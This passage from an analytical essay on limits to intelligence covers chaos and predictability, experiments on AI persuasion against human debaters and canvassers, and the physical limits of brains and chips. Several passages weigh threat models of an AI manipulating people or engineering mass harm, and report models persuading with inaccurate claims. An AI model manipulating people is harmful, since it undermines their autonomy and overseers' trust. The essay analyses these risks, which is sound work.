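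If people repeatedly succeeded at such lessons, universality would be more likely, particularly if the ideas came from machines with very different designs. These successes could never rule out closure, since there might always be another idea that nobody had tried to teach. Particular claims of closure are easier to refute. An explanation of consciousness that people could understand and test would show that McGinn was wrong, though Fodor could still be right.

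A single useful achievement that proved impossible to explain would refute the argument that a superintelligence would only be more efficient than humans. Wolpert's worry about finite symbols needs a different test, such as building a physical device that reliably solves problems no ordinary computer can solve, which nobody has done.

For now, universality is well supported if it means that people can follow and check any reasoning, because they can do so in small steps on paper. The stronger claim that people can grasp every idea is a reasonable guess based on a few centuries of science, during which they have come to understand much that would once have seemed beyond them. Closure also remains possible, but mainly because chimpanzees show that a mind can lack whole subjects without being able to notice.

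## Predicting and persuading people

Even a mind that could grasp every idea might be unable to predict what a particular person will do next week, because human behaviour may be chaotic, like the path of a pinball. If so, no mind could predict or steer people very well, and a superintelligence would have less power over us than its other abilities suggest.

### Why forecasts run out

A system is chaotic if small errors in our knowledge of it grow exponentially. After a time *t*, an initial error δ₀ becomes roughly

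δ(*t*) ≈ δ₀e^(λ*t*),

where λ measures how quickly the system amplifies errors. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some size Δ that we can't accept, which happens at

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The length of a forecast grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same amount of time, about 2.3/λ. Adding ten times that amount requires measurements ten billion times as precise.

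Jeffrey Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works this out for a simplified table on which a ball bounces without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them are at least *L* = 5 centimetres wide. Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart:

1. They hit the curved edge at slightly different points, where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The directions differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*.
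2. A ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrived, which doubles the difference. The paths now diverge by at least 2*d*/*R*.
3. When the balls reach the next disk, they are at least 2*L*/*R* × *d* apart, which is 5*d*.

So the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. Someone who can locate the ball to a tenth of a millimetre can forecast about three bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine more, because nine bounces multiply the error by at least 5⁹, which is almost two million. After about 12 bounces, even an error that began at the width of an atom is larger than the radius of a disk.

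Heninger treats the width of an atom as the limit on precision because, under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. For an 80-gram steel ball, the principle allows much greater precision, enough to predict roughly 20 bounces. But 20 bounces is still not many, and real disks are made of vibrating atoms and are never smooth enough for such precision.

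Weather is the classic natural example. AI Impacts puts the limit of useful forecasts at about ten days, after which a detailed simulation of the atmosphere does worse than historical averages.

### Is a brain like a pinball table?

In *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger and Aysja Johnson investigated whether brains are chaotic too. Their evidence comes largely from a 2003 review by Korn and Faure and is strongest for small parts of the nervous system. Equations for the squid's giant nerve fibre can produce steady, regular or chaotic activity. Experiments on the fibre show similar behaviour, although some used electrical or chemical conditions that no living squid would encounter. Connected neurons from guinea pigs were unambiguously chaotic, with errors doubling every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

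Sensory systems can switch between regular and chaotic activity. A retina that receives fewer than nine flashes of light a second responds to each one in the same way. As the flashes speed up, its response repeats only every second flash, then every fourth, and above 15 flashes a second it becomes chaotic. In rabbits, the part of the brain that first processes smells is normally chaotic, but it settles into a regular rhythm when the animal meets a smell it has learned. A brain may therefore become more predictable when it recognises something.

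The evidence for chaos in the whole human brain is weaker. Researchers record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, each of which picks up signals from millions of neurons. They disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise. Chaos is clear only during epileptic seizures, when forecast errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, measurements a million times more precise would extend a forecast by six to ten seconds.

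Heninger and Johnson conclude that nobody could completely predict or control a human brain, but they concede that they can't show that chaos continues through every level from atoms to behaviour. If disturbances average out at some intermediate level, such as the firing of neurons, the remaining uncertainty comes from a person's surroundings, which somebody else might control. Otherwise, complete control would require precise atomic-scale signals inside the person's head.

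Even if chaos in neurons did carry through to behaviour, it would rule out only detailed forecasts. A commuter's colleagues can predict that she will catch the 8.15 train tomorrow, although nobody can predict which of her neurons will fire. AI Impacts accepts that much behaviour is predictable, either because the relevant parts of the brain are not chaotic or because their chaos has stable averages. There is good evidence that chaos occurs in nervous systems, but little evidence that it governs the choices a persuader would want to influence.

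Chaos does make some stories about superintelligence implausible. In one, a machine says something that slightly alters a person's tone of voice, starting a long chain of events that ends, as planned, with microscopic factories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts also doubts that a machine could copy someone's brain, test messages on the copy and choose the one that works, because the copy would stop matching the original within about a second. This second argument is weaker, because a message that persuaded 90 of 100 slightly different copies would probably persuade the original too, unless the averages themselves changed chaotically.

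### Swedish chief executives

Chaos is also part of the earlier argument that intelligence helps less with long-term goals. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they go, until they are no better than a simple rule of thumb, which takes limited skill to apply.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage, if any. An AI adviser can explain how a decision will improve something measurable, such as market share. An AI chief executive whose strategy was too deep for people to follow would have to ask the board to trust it blindly. The strategy would be like a chess sacrifice whose only justification is an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and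 Edelman are also sceptical that superior intelligence helps much with manipulation, and give the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone.

The Swedish data come from tests that men took when they entered the army. The scores below are the number of standard deviations each group was above the average.

| Occupation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 |
| Economists | +1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 |
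| Political scientists | +0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 |
| Mayors | +0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | +0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | +0.4 |

The differences between the professionals and the leaders are small, and among chief executives the pattern is reversed. Those at the largest firms, whose decisions presumably affect more people for longer, scored highest. Barak and Edelman add that if this kind of intelligence were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average. But doctors don't come from the top 0.1 per cent either, and Barak and Edelman think this intelligence matters more in fields such as medicine than in leadership.

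The occupations also don't divide neatly into short-term and long-term ones. A reader of the essay pointed out that mathematicians may follow a research programme for decades, while many companies plan only as far as the next quarter. Another reader objected that an AI needs only one long-term plan that people can't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists.

### Planning without forecasting

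Chaos does not make long-term planning useless. People eradicated smallpox, even though it took many years and depended on governments whose actions nobody could have predicted in detail. Anyone who cites chaos as an argument against superhuman planning therefore has to explain why it allows human plans to work but would prevent much better ones from working.

One way to plan in a chaotic world is to avoid the chaos, as expert pinball players do when they catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that returns it to them. A builder who can't predict next month's storms can still put up a strong roof. A better planner might find more such strategies.

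Another way is to control a system without predicting it far ahead. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. AI Impacts explains that controlling a chaotic system requires correcting errors before they grow too large. The system's sensitivity can even help, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect. A persuader who gets a reply every minute or so can make similar corrections, although people can notice what is happening and end the conversation.

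Continued progress in science suggests that many of the regularities that make the world predictable are still undiscovered. Nobody has shown that people have already found most of them, which would make the case for a low ceiling much stronger. Nobody has shown how many of the undiscovered ones concern human behaviour either, but researchers have measured how well machines can change people's minds.

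### Talking to 19 language models

Early results suggested that machines and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was only 0.02 standard deviations, though results varied widely between studies. The newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

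In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked 76,977 adults in the UK to discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

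On average, the models moved people by 9.4 points. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. They also compared what made the models more persuasive:

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
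| Extra training in persuasion, for models that anyone can download | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.6 |
| Extra training in persuasion, for commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the individual participant | 0.4 |

The small effect of personal information is surprising, because many people have feared messages tailored to each voter. The number of factual claims a model made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. But the changes that increased the number of claims tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, almost 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker ones. Falsehood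 itself didn't seem to help, since a model that the researchers told to invent information was no more persuasive.

Facts may matter less for some models than for others. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found no overall benefit from the same kind of instruction. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. They also compared four models with a real campaign advertisement on immigration, and all four were more persuasive.

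### Machines against paid persuaders

Comparing machines with people is fair only if the people try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore offered quiz takers money for correct answers, and human persuaders money for getting quiz takers to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recommendation 67.5 per cent of the time, and the human persuaders' recommendation 59.9 per cent of the time. The gap was about three percentage points when the recommended answer was right and ten when it was wrong. But Claude became less persuasive over the course of the quiz, while the human persuaders did not.

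In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger opponents for the AI. They included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The people they tried to persuade didn't know whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

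| Persuader | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

No debater or member of the public had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. The highest estimate for a person was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. Among listeners who had opposed a statement at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on which group the person belonged to.

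The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours to practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In a direct comparison, their measured improvement was 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Go players learned much more from Go programs, but they had years to do it.

Speed seems to account for most of the AI's advantage. The models answered in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to about the debaters' pace and length, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. By the strict definition, the advantage is a difference of degree, because a debater with enough time could write just as much. The tie might mean that champions are close to the limit of what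 anyone can achieve in 54 words, or equally that these models were no better than champions at choosing their words.

AI was also better at changing people's behaviour. In a separate test, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity that the canvassers' firm had spent years raising money for. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

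Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could contact again, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. All the conversations were between strangers, in writing, with listeners who were paid for their attention. A friend, a doctor or a skilled politician speaking face to face might do better than anyone in the table.

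### Are the gains levelling off?

By 2024, making models larger did little to make their single written messages more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and a model that always does both can't become more persuasive by improving at either.

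Persuasion in conversation has not plateaued in this way so far, but it grows slowly with model size. The *Science* study found a gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, adding ten points would take about two million times as much computing power. Better training could raise persuasion faster, as the two versions of GPT-4o show, but nobody has found a reliable curve for those gains.

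Chen and colleagues ran two rounds of tests, in August and November 2025, which allow a rough check on newer models. The rounds differed in design, so their results are not directly comparable, but both included Grok 4. On the minimum wage, the other three models in August beat Grok 4 by an average of about 1 percentage point, and their successors in November beat it by about 4. This suggests continued improvement, but the change could be due to chance.

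A limit on changing opinions would not necessarily limit changes in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, with 14,779 participants, in which an AI asked people in conversation to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Eight approaches each raised the share who signed, by between 16.2 and 23.7 points, and the most effective was a combination of the others. This narrow range suggests that the choice of approach matters less than getting people to have the conversation.

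### Have people already found most of what moves people?

Persuasion should be a strong case for the exploration argument, because orators, priests and advertisers have had good reason to discover what moves people and have practised on billions of listeners. The experiments support the argument to some extent. The AI models won mainly by supplying more facts and arguments, which is an old method, and the approaches in the petition study came from existing research.

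But researchers had told most of these models how to persuade, so the models had little chance to show new strategies. Chen and colleagues let their models choose their own strategies in about half of the conversations. They then used other language models to identify the strategies, and all ten that were found were familiar, such as appealing to values or affirming the listener's concerns. This is weak evidence that no other strategies exist, because both the models that persuaded and the models that classified the strategies had learned from human writing.

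People also had poor feedback in their long search for better ways to persuade. A Go player finds out within hours who won, but a preacher or canvasser can't tell which of the people who said yes would have done so anyway. Finding out takes a comparison group, which persuaders have rarely had. This may be why the canvassers, after thousands of conversations each, did no better than amateurs selected through a three-week tournament.

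The methods that persuade people can also change as people learn to recognise them. AI Impacts makes a similar point about financial markets, where a pattern tends to disappear once traders exploit it. If persuasion works the same way, no search for such methods could be final, because new ones would become possible as old ones stopped working.

Religions work through family, ritual and years of shared life, but no experiment here lasted longer than a few short conversations. Religions may therefore influence people in powerful ways that these experiments can't detect. It is also not yet known how much a machine could influence someone who talked to it every day for ten years.

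The claim that people have found most of what moves people is therefore plausible for the broad kinds of appeal, but wrong about how effectively anyone can use them in a written conversation. A machine could search further by predicting people's responses, much as Tuckute's team did with sentences and brain scans. The persuasion training in the *Science* study was partly a search of this kind, and it added only 0.6 points for commercial models. However, it could choose only among replies that existing models had written, so it would have missed any appeal those models had not produced.

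## The physical limits of brains and machines

In the persuasion experiments, machines beat champion debaters mainly by writing faster. Brains are slow largely because of what they are made of, which training can't change. This material also limits how large a brain can grow and how reliably its parts work. Machines avoid many of these limits, but not all.

### Why brains are not bigger

An adult's brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but uses 20 per cent of the energy the body burns at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011). A newborn's brain uses 65 per cent. A bigger brain would need more food. *The Flatland Fallacy* points out that a brain must also be small enough for live birth. A much wider pelvis would make birth easier but walking upright harder.

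Wiring is a deeper problem. Neurons send signals along thin fibres called axons, which have to be longer in a bigger brain. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster. Doubling the speed therefore means doubling the width twice (1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 2). The axon is then four times as wide, uses four times the energy and takes up 16 times the space, because its cross-section grows with the square of its width.

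In larger brains, signals take longer to arrive and a smaller share of neurons are directly connected. Despite these compromises, wiring takes up a larger share of the brain. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, the blogger tsvibt estimates that white matter, which consists of insulated axons, makes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain and half of a human's. Cows don't seem smarter than mice, though their brains are more than 100 times as large.

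Primates avoid part of this problem. In most mammals, neurons get bigger as brains grow, so each gram holds fewer of them. The neuroscientist Jon Kaas and colleagues found that this hardly happens in primates. Doubling a primate's brain mass roughly doubles its number of neurons, whereas doubling a rodent's adds only about 60 per cent. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

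Smaller neurons would shorten the wiring, but they would be too unreliable. A neuron produces its signals by opening tiny valves, called ion channels, which heat can also open by accident. A thick axon has so many channels that a few accidental openings make little difference. In an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

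Simon Laughlin, who worked out this limit with colleagues, doubts that brains face a hard ceiling like the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns, with each improvement taking more resources and achieving less. This is a good argument against much bigger or more finely built brains, but a weaker one against better-organised brains. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that a brain may gain abilities by using existing areas for new tasks, without needing more energy. Reading is an example.

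The biologist Gerhard Roth and others have found that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals use the same basic arrangement of circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory. Since separate lineages arrived at this design, there may be little room to improve on it using neurons. The similarity is not evidence of a limit on systems made from other materials, because all of these brains are made of neurons.

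### The price of improving one ability

Natural selection would presumably have given people more of any mental ability that was cheap and always useful. Often an ability is useful only up to a point. Suppose that someone looking for ideas gets a reward of

*F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*)

from spending *t* seconds on one approach, and needs 5 seconds to switch to another. The reward per second is *F*(*t*)/(*t* + 5), which is highest when she switches after about 2.9 seconds. A drug that doubled her persistence would cut her reward from 0.104 to 0.090 per second. The same drug would help someone who gave up after one second, raising the reward from 0.075 to 0.100.

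Real drugs sometimes behave like this. In 2005 Randall, Shneerson and File found that modafinil, which increases alertness, improved performance in people with lower IQs but not in those with higher IQs.

Improving one ability can harm another. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied Shereshevskii, a man whose memory seemed to have no limits but who had trouble recognising faces because every change of expression made them look different to him. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* cites evidence that drugs may trade long-term memory against working memory. *Brain stimulation for treatment and enhancement in children* reports similar trade-offs from electrical brain stimulation, though only in laboratory tasks unlike everyday life.

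These drawbacks depend on circumstances. tsvibt describes a rule called Algernon's law: if evolution could have made a change to the brain and did not, the change probably doesn't help people leave more descendants. The rule has exceptions. A brain that burned twice as much energy might have starved its owner 50,000 years ago, but today its owner would just need a few extra meals. People may also want intelligence for purposes other than having children.

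### What selection might add to human brains

The most ambitious biological proposals involve choosing genes before birth. A *polygenic score* adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. According to tsvibt, existing scores account for more than 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Rounding this down to a third, tsvibt calculates that choosing genes that score 10 standard deviations above average would raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

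This guess assumes that the effects keep adding up far outside the range anyone has measured. Part of the correlation may also come from family circumstances rather than genes. Nobody yet knows how to give such a cell all the chemical marks on its DNA that healthy development requires.

The other routes are equally speculative. tsvibt's optimistic ceiling for editing the genes in adult brains is two or three standard deviations. Implants that link distant brain areas would probably need more than a million connections, but current ones provide fewer than 10,000. The essay's summary table is labelled "made-up numbers".

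tsvibt's goal is to create many people seven standard deviations above average, which also provides a test of the exploration argument. If ability follows a bell curve, about one person in 800 billion is that far above average. Among the 117 billion people ever born, the expected number is 0.15, so the chance that even one has lived is about one in seven. All of human history would therefore be too small a sample to show what such a brain can do, even if every gene it needed already existed. But nobody knows whether the bell curve holds so far out.

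Even such a person might have no new kinds of ability. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why sexual reproduction makes new kinds of ability unlikely in a single person. If an ability needs ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 has all ten, which is too rare for selection to favour the parts strongly. Complex mental machinery therefore has to be common to nearly everyone, and individuals differ mostly in how well it works. An engineer, by contrast, can add ten new parts at once.

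### Why chips do not think ten million times faster

A neuron can fire up to about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. The ratio is ten million, but one processor cycle does far less than a neuron does when it combines signals from thousands of others before firing.

The brain also does an enormous amount of work in parallel. If a single processor core gave one cycle to each of a brain's roughly 100 billion neurons in turn, a full round would take 50 seconds, during which a neuron could fire 10,000 times. Even if one cycle could do a neuron's work, which is a very generous assumption, the core would run 10,000 times slower than the brain. A fast artificial mind needs a huge number of circuits working in parallel, as well as a program that makes them think.

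If Anyone Builds It allows for some of this in a rough calculation:

1. Transistors switch billions of times a second, and the fastest neurons fire about 100 times a second. Taking one billion for the transistors, the ratio is ten million.
2. Suppose that doing the work of one neural signal takes 1,000 transistor operations, each of which must wait for the one before.
3. Ten million divided by 1,000 leaves a machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person.

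A machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human would do as much thinking in about 3.65 days as a person could do in a century.

*If Anyone Builds It* presents this as an illustration of what physics allows, not as a prediction. The calculation assumes that somebody has built enough circuits and knows how to organise them. It also leaves out the processing that determines whether a neuron fires, and scientists disagree about how many transistors that would take.

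Current systems can be compared with people only on particular tasks. In the persuasion experiments, the models produced words more than 500 times as fast as the debaters. But that measures only writing speed, and a fast model can still make mistakes that a slower person would avoid.

Speed also changes which methods are practical. *Plenty of Room Above Us* observes that neurons firing 200 times a second can complete only about 100 sequential steps in half a second, so a brain can't quickly perform a computation that needs more. A processor completes a billion cycles in that time. The brain relies on doing many things at once, whereas a machine can also follow a very long sequence of steps.

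### Size, memory, copying and self-modification

The skull limits how large a brain can grow, but engineers can fill a building with chips and then build another. Computer parts can also be more reliable than neurons. Scientific American warned in 2011 that transistors would become unpredictable once they shrank to about 10 nanometres, because of stray atoms. Chip makers have since changed the transistor's shape and kept fitting more of them onto chips. Evolution can seldom make this kind of redesign because it has to modify what already exists.

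Machines also remember far more. François Chollet, the AI researcher Yudkowsky was replying to, thinks this matters less than it seems. In a later post, which Alex Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet describes intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into general knowledge. This efficiency has an upper limit, and Chollet thinks humans are already close to it. In his view, making a mind more intelligent is like making a ball rounder, and people can get most of a machine's other advantages from tools such as notebooks and calculators.

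Towell answers that a notebook stores facts but doesn't help anyone relate hundreds of them at once. A person can still consider only about seven at a time, and so misses any pattern that appears only when all of them are considered together. Towell's example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem that decades of human effort had not solved. A protein's shape depends on many parts influencing one another.

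Towell is right that notes don't enlarge working memory, but some patterns involving hundreds of facts are still easy for people. For example, a lamp might be on whenever an odd number of 500 switches are up. You can't tell whether it is on from the positions of only 499 switches, but a child could work it out by going along the whole row and keeping track of "odd" or "even". A small working memory becomes a serious limit only when a problem has no step-by-step method like this, or when nobody can find one. Proteins may be such a case, at least for people.

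Perhaps the clearest advantage of machines over brains is that they can be copied. It takes more than 20 years to raise and educate an engineer, and her knowledge is lost when she dies, whereas a company can copy a trained AI model in minutes and run thousands of copies together.

Adding minds doesn't always help much. Yudkowsky cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with guidance from four strong players. Yudkowsky blames slow human speech for the inefficiency of large groups, and expects artificial minds to share their thoughts much faster. But identical copies would tend to make the same mistakes, unlike a varied group of people.

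A machine might also improve itself by changing its own program. People can barely inspect how they think, and *Plenty of Room Above Us* treats the method of loci as a limited example of what editing a mind could achieve. Engineers can already read and change every number in a neural network. Predicting a change's effects is much harder, as the long effort to explain the retinal networks shows. A machine editing itself would face the same difficulty, but it could test each change on a copy first.

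### Limits that bind machines too

The fastest axons carry signals at about 75 metres a second, so a signal takes at least 2 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light covers 600 kilometres in that time, and no signal can travel faster than light. A machine that thought at human speed could therefore be 600 kilometres wide, and signals could still cross it as quickly as they cross a brain. A machine that thought faster would have to be smaller, because its signals would have less time to cross it.

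| Speed of thought, compared with a human | Greatest width with a brain's relative delay |
|---|---|
| The same | 600 km |
| 100 times | 6 km |
| 10,000 times | 60 m |
| 10 million times | 6 cm |

Signals in cables travel somewhat slower than light, so the true widths are smaller. A larger machine could still work, but its distant parts would have to act more like separate minds exchanging messages. A city-sized computer, for example, might store an enormous amount of knowledge but be unable to think as one very fast mind.

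Energy sets another limit. Erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An AI chip that draws 700 watts and performs 10¹⁵ steps a second uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules a step, more than 200 million times as much. Each step handles many bits, so the comparison exaggerates the inefficiency, but there is still much room for improvement.

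A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A machine that used the same energy per thought and worked 10,000 times as fast would use 200 kilowatts, a small amount for a data centre. But nobody has built a machine that does everything a brain does at that efficiency.

Extra speed barely helps with some problems. If each extra item doubles the number of possibilities to check, a machine 10,000 times as fast can handle only 13 more items in the same time, since 2¹³ is 8,192, and one a million times as fast can handle about 20 more. A better method helps far more. If it multiplied the work for each extra item by 1.1 instead of 2, the same effort that handled 50 items would handle more than 360. For NP-hard problems, though, probably no method is fast enough for every large case.

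In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala accepts that the explosive growth in possibilities limits what intelligence can achieve, but points out that humans may be far from those limits, as they clearly are in chess. Sotala is responding to writers who infer from this growth that extra intelligence soon stops being useful.

### Near the minimum or near the maximum?

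Evolution might show where humans stand between the least intelligence a civilisation needs and the most that is worth having. Bostrom places us near the minimum when he remarks that humans are probably the stupidest species able to start a civilisation. A reader commenting on a post by the blogger DragonGod argues that people 20,000 years ago had essentially the same mental abilities as people now, and that they built civilisations very quickly by evolutionary standards. Their slightly less intelligent ancestors had lived for millions of years without doing so. On this reasoning, humans are like the first amphibian to crawl onto a beach with primitive lungs, long before other animals evolved to breathe air much better.

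If people had full language 135,000 years ago, they went more than 100,000 years without farms or cities, so "almost at once" is misleading. They may have been clever enough all along but needed a warmer, steadier climate or larger populations. In that case, humans could be well above the minimum intelligence needed for civilization.

James Miles argues in Philosophy Now (2024) that intelligence has a maximum. He follows the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted eight major transitions in the history of life, ending with language-based intelligence. Only one species in more than a billion has made that last transition. Miles thinks other animals' intelligence stays below a low limit because cleverer animals are better at cheating, which keeps their groups small. Language and shared ideas let humans live together in thousands. After that, according to Miles, culture held groups together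 and natural selection could no longer make humans smarter.

The last step is doubtful, because selection acts on any inherited difference that affects how many children people have, and culture doesn't remove all such differences. The rarity of language is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the billion species are worms, insects and other animals that couldn't make the transition in one step, so they shouldn't all be counted as independent attempts.

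But if Miles is right, human brains stopped improving soon after they became good enough for civilisation, which would put us near the minimum needed for it, as Bostrom believes. Miles applies the ceiling only to minds that evolve naturally, and still regards advanced AI as dangerous.

It is harder to tell whether the benefits of more intelligence would have outweighed its drawbacks. Yudkowsky argues that the growth of our ancestors' brains over the past few million years shows that the benefits of a larger brain were increasing, since selection would not otherwise have kept favoring an organ that uses so much energy. That is reasonable for the period of growth, but it doesn't settle whether further growth would have helped, because brains may have stopped growing when the benefits ran out or when birth became too dangerous. A 2025 review, *How does cognition determine an individual’s fitness?*,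 predicts that better cognition will help some animals survive and breed but not others, because brain tissue uses a lot of energy in every species.

### Does intelligence have a single scale?

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so minds cannot be ranked on a single scale and "smarter than humans" has no meaning. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person can, but squirrels are not smarter than people. Kelly adds that every design involves trade-offs, so no mind could be best at everything. He also argues that intelligence must have a limit, since nothing else in physics is infinite, and asks why human intelligence could not be that limit.

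Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that any single score for general intelligence depends on an arbitrary choice of tasks and weights. They expect AI to remain "strange", combining superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. One silly mistake or brilliant result therefore doesn't show how capable a system is at other tasks.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell replies to Kelly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He says that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's standard we are not smarter than they are. Yet their survival depends on us, so a species can do worse on some dimensions and still dominate another species. Trained people can match the best chimpanzee on one test of short-term memory, but Kelly's squirrel example supports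 the same point.

Russell also notes that a machine could be better on every relevant dimension. It would then score higher overall however we weighted those dimensions. The definition of superintelligence doesn't require a single scale either. On Kelly's last question, a limit to intelligence could exist and still be far above human ability. Chess and Go programs show that the limit is far above human ability in at least those two games.

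Kelly's essay also gives a reason to expect new kinds of ability. Birds flap their wings, but engineers learned to fly with fixed wings and propellers, which no animal has. Kelly expects engineers likewise to invent ways of thinking that don't exist in nature, and sees this as the main benefit of AI, but declines to call the results superhuman.

### A mind and its surroundings

Chollet raises a different objection in a 2017 essay, arguing that intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, surroundings and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to control eight arms, and a clever child who grew up alone in the jungle would never learn to read. He concludes that improving only the brain would achieve little, just as a faster conveyor belt doesn't speed up a factory whose other machines stay the same. He adds that people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve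 correspondingly exceptional things.

Chollet also appeals to the *no free lunch* theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that we don't live among all possible problems. Suppose that a coin has come up heads 1,000 times in a row. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, the next flip would still be even odds, and learning would be useless. In our more orderly world, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another head at 1,001 in 1,002, and that is a much better guess. A method can thus be general enough for the real world without working in every imaginable one. (Towell uses the same theorem against Chollet's round ball, and the same reply weakens that argument.)

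Yudkowsky answers more broadly that Chollet's reasoning would also show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, which depend on their surroundings too. He adds that no person could invent all of Go strategy alone and then beat the masters, but AlphaGo Zero did so in three days.

That example shows that one system can outdo a whole culture, but few real-world tasks allow such rapid practice. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that thought alone can solve problems such as ageing, which scientists must study through experiments on living cells. If the cells took a week to grow, a machine that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person would have to wait the equivalent of 192 years.

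A formula called Amdahl's law shows how much such waiting matters. If a share *p* of a project's time goes on thinking, and thinking becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

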